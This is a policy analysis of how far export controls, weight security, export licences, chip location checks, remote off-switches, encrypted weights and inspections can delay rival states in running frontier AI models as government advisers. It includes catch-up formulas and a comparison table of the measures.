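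Copying and efficiency probably have the largest effect. Lin and Heim's RAND article says that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. If a rival has 1/R of the computing power that the leader used for a model, and relies only on this general progress, it will match that model after about

8 × log₂ R months.

The formula puts a rival with half the computing power eight months behind, and one with a tenth about 27 months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, took about an eleventh of the computation of OpenAI's GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The formula predicts a delay of about 28 months for that gap, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5.

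Distillation may explain part of the difference. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power but probably not a tenfold one. Moonshot may also have better algorithms than average, or a model that does better on tests than in use.

### When slower training reaches the leader's office

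A state can acquire a better adviser or train one, and it will use whichever comes first. If it can acquire each of the leader's models after d months, and its own developers match that model after e months, its delay is the smaller of d and e.

Suppose e is nine months without controls, and controls halve the computing power available for training. By the formula above, e rises to 17 months.

| Delay in acquiring weights | Delay without controls | Delay with controls | Added by controls |
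|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Never acquires any | 9 months | 17 months | 8 months |

The table treats the two delays as independent. That is reasonable for theft, because a thief who takes an American company's weights doesn't depend on any Chinese training run. It is less reasonable for open release, because Chinese companies train most of the best open-weight models. If a lack of chips slowed Moonshot by eight months, a government in Moscow or Pyongyang that relied on Moonshot's releases would wait eight months longer. Controls on China's training could therefore delay advisers in countries that train no large models of their own.

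Newer models may also need more chips to run. If they keep growing as they did from DeepSeek's V3 to K3, fourfold in 19 months, and engineers can't compress them further, a state that needs 16 H200s to run the best open-weight model of 2026 would need 64 for the best one in early 2028. The 48 extra chips would matter little to China, but an embargoed state would have to smuggle them in, for about $5.4 million at the October price, or keep using its older model.

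### Would an older adviser give worse advice?

A delay matters to a head of government only if the newer model gives better advice. Tests of other abilities give mixed results. In mathematics, one generation can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 open conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, while the older GPT-5.5 settled none. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability with two models released in April 2026.

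Programs can check the answers in both fields but not in bargaining, where Shah and colleagues found that more capable models did no better. The models they tested are now old, and the experiment didn't cover long plans or intelligence analysis, where a newer model could be more useful.

General scores don't settle the question either. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 index points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few officials who had used both GPT models would call them equally good, but the index doesn't measure whether a minister who consulted GPT-5 would have made a worse decision.

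Forecasting is a fairer test, because researchers can give an old and a new model the same documents and score both on events that happened after both had finished training. A large difference in scores would mean that even a six-month delay puts a rival's leaders at a disadvantage in predicting what another government will do. If the difference were small, a state could keep the same adviser for years and lose little, however many chips its opponent used to train newer models.

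## What other measures could affect a rival running acquired weights?

Guarding the weights is the only measure already in use that can keep a small AI adviser out of a rival's hands, and it works only for models that developers keep closed. Once a rival has an unencrypted copy, no licence rule can take it back. Chips that need regular permission to keep working could in principle make it possible to shut down even a sixteen-chip deployment, but they are years away, and the chips that rivals already own lack this feature.

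### Keeping the weights from being stolen

A developer can limit how many employees and machines have access to the complete weights file, and it can monitor every connection through which a copy could leave. It can also cap each machine's outgoing traffic, because the weights are far larger than the answers the machine sends. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, while a 20,000-token answer is about 100 kilobytes of text. With a cap of one megabyte a second, copying a file as large as K3's from a machine would take 18 days, but the machine could still send ten such answers a second.

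Governments have a reason to demand more security than a company would choose to pay for. A company that loses control of its weights may lose some sales, but its government's main rival may end up using the same AI adviser as the government.

Open-weight releases limit what even perfect security against theft can achieve. Suppose spies can copy each closed model three months after its release, and open-weight developers need nine months to match it. Stopping all theft would delay the rival by another six months, and then it could download an open model that is just as good.

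### Licences for models

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the export control list for the first time, under the classification 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed denial for all but a list of favoured countries. BIS believed no model had yet reached the threshold.

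The classification did not cover published weights or any closed model that took less computation to train than the largest published one. Each bigger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. Under the earlier assumptions, training K3 took roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would have been exempt even if Moonshot had kept it closed.

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on chips covered by American rules. Under the rule, a Chinese company that trained a very large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the model to Moscow. BIS never enforced the rule, so it never tested this claim. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026.

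By then the Commerce Department had tried a different approach, requiring licences for foreign users. Its order led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

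Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, or remote access to one, as an export. The order relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

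While it lasted, the order cut off allied governments that used Anthropic's service, but it would not have affected a rival running a stolen copy on its own chips. It could have slowed distillation, which requires a steady supply of the model's answers.

A licence rule works on people who have something to lose. An exporter with offices and customers in the United States will usually apply for a licence, because BIS can fine it or bar it from trading. A thief sent by a government has already broken more serious laws, and that government won't hand him over. The rule can still make theft harder indirectly, for example by keeping a company from storing its weights in a country where spies could easily reach them.

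Published weights cannot be recalled, because everyone who downloaded K3 has a complete copy that works without any contact with Moonshot. The United States could order American websites to remove the weights, but existing copies would still run, and websites elsewhere could keep offering them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions by any single country are unlikely to contain open models and may push users towards services nobody supervises. A government that wants secret advice would avoid supervised services even without such restrictions.

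### Chips that report where they are

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is at most

300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres away.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) says the software version of this location check is achievable in the near term. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

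Nvidia already sells software that does part of this, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is equal to about 2 percent of the AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025 alone. Nvidia plans to make the software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that Nvidia designed the location feature first for its Blackwell chips, because the previous generation, which includes the H200, has fewer of the necessary security features.

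Congress may soon tighten the rules by passing the Chip Security Act, which would require chip companies to know where their exported chips are, through signals, inspections or sworn statements from customers. In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it is not yet law. The chip industry's association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

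A location check would help most against an embargoed state. If a dealer in Malaysia had to account for every chip, investigators could notice that two servers were missing and prosecute him, and the state would find it harder to buy replacements. But the two servers would keep running. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software cannot switch a chip off, and Infobae notes that the Act would not require a way to do so. The check matters much less for China, which doesn't need smuggled chips to run an adviser.

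### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could instead require a fresh licence at regular intervals. In one design Ansari describes, engineers spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. A signed message from the licensing authority tops up the allowance, and if it runs out, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it guards. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add up to about half a percent of the transistors in an H100.

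A milder version from RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. If every part of K3's work slowed down equally, an answer that takes 20 minutes on sixteen H200s would take about 33 hours.

A licence built into each chip would apply equally strictly to deployments of any size. It would cover a customer with sixteen H200s, whom the November limit on rented chips does not cover.

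Off-switches of this kind are also years away. Ansari lists them among the mechanisms that still need research and development. For chips that count and limit their own operations, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of them are in use. If work began now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. However, the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 did not make remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

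The political objection may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its adviser. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, in response to American calls for only location checks. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

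Older chips would keep working until they wore out. If a tenth failed every year, then after about four years an embargoed state with 24 H200s would have fewer than the 16 it needs to run K3. If by then it could buy only licensed chips, it would have to use a smaller model or find another supplier. China makes its own chips, would have no reason to build an American switch into them, and could sell them to the embargoed state.

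### Encrypted weights

Encryption would make a stolen copy of the weights, a 1,560-gigabyte file, useless without the right hardware. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key separately. It releases the key only after the chip provides a digital signature proving that it is an approved type of chip running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the server's owner cannot read.

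Much of the hardware already exists, because cloud companies use it to protect customers' data. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area of this kind. Any model as large as K3 must run on several chips, and Ansari writes that the protected area could not yet cover work spread that way, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. He also considers the technology unready for use against a determined state, because researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in similar protected areas on ordinary processors.

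Protection against theft of the weights has to hold on every machine that handles the model. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of a study of chips with built-in guarantees that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. A developer that serves millions of customers runs copies on many machines, and its researchers need to work with the weights during training.

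Encryption also can't protect weights that a state already holds in readable form, because the state can run them on any chip with enough memory, including one from Huawei. Gomes hopes that hardware safeguards will let developers distribute open models widely while someone monitors their use. That would work only for future models whose developers chose to lock them, not for K3, whose weights are already public.

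### Could inspectors find a few dozen chips?

States could also agree to limit AI and let inspectors check. Ansari says inspections of data centres are possible now but take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspectors also need to know where to go, and a state might declare its large data centres but leave out two servers in the head of government's building.

The usual methods for finding undeclared sites look for heat and electricity use. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. The desk workload's two servers would use about 530, a seventh as much, in a building that may use far more for lighting and air conditioning. The search workload would use nearly seven times as much as BLOOM did. Ansari adds that no published study measures how often power readings would lead to false alarms about training, so it would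 be hard to give a reliable minimum size for a detectable site even for training, the easier case.

Counting chips has a similar weakness. Suppose China declared all 955,000 of the H100-equivalents that controls can't affect, and inspectors confirmed the total to within 0.1 percent. The error would still be 955 chips, enough for 59 copies of the desk's deployment. Random testing also works poorly on small numbers. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand for tampering. The chance of catching at least one of n tampered devices is

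1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63 percent for a thousand devices and 1.6 percent for sixteen. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain outside any such system, and argue that it could still govern the most powerful models.

Intelligence agencies might be better than instruments at finding computing sites. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to search for violations, and an engineer who talks or an intercepted order can reveal a site of any size. The Chinese military laboratory's request for sixteen H100s became known because the laboratory published it.

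Even inspectors in the room would see only sixteen chips running a language model, as they might in a hospital or a bank. To learn whether it was advising on a war, they would have to read the questions it was asked, and no government would allow that. An agreement to limit the training of new models would be easier to check, because training needs thousands of chips. But it would leave existing advisers running, and it would stop the leading country from making a rival's acquired model obsolete by releasing successors faster.

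### The measures compared

| Measure | What it reaches | What it misses | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Theft of closed models | Open-weight models and copies already taken | Yes, to varying standards |
| Export licences for weights | Companies that transfer closed models lawfully | Thieves and published weights | No, BIS never enforced 4E091 and has removed it |
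| Licences for access to a model | Foreign users of a company's service | A rival with its own copy | No, the only order lasted from 12 to 30 June |
| Location checks | Newer chips whose operators take part | Older and Chinese chips, and it stops none from running | Partly |
| Chips that need permission | Future chips, in any number | Older and Chinese chips | No |
| Encrypted weights | Stolen files of closed models | Published weights and readable copies | Partly, but not proven against states |
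| Inspections by agreement | Declared sites and large hidden ones | A few dozen chips in a government building | No agreement, though inspections are feasible |

None of these measures lets the United States stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. The Chinese government could stop them. Its own leaders would still have the models, but Russia's and North Korea's AI advisers would fall behind unless China shared the weights privately.
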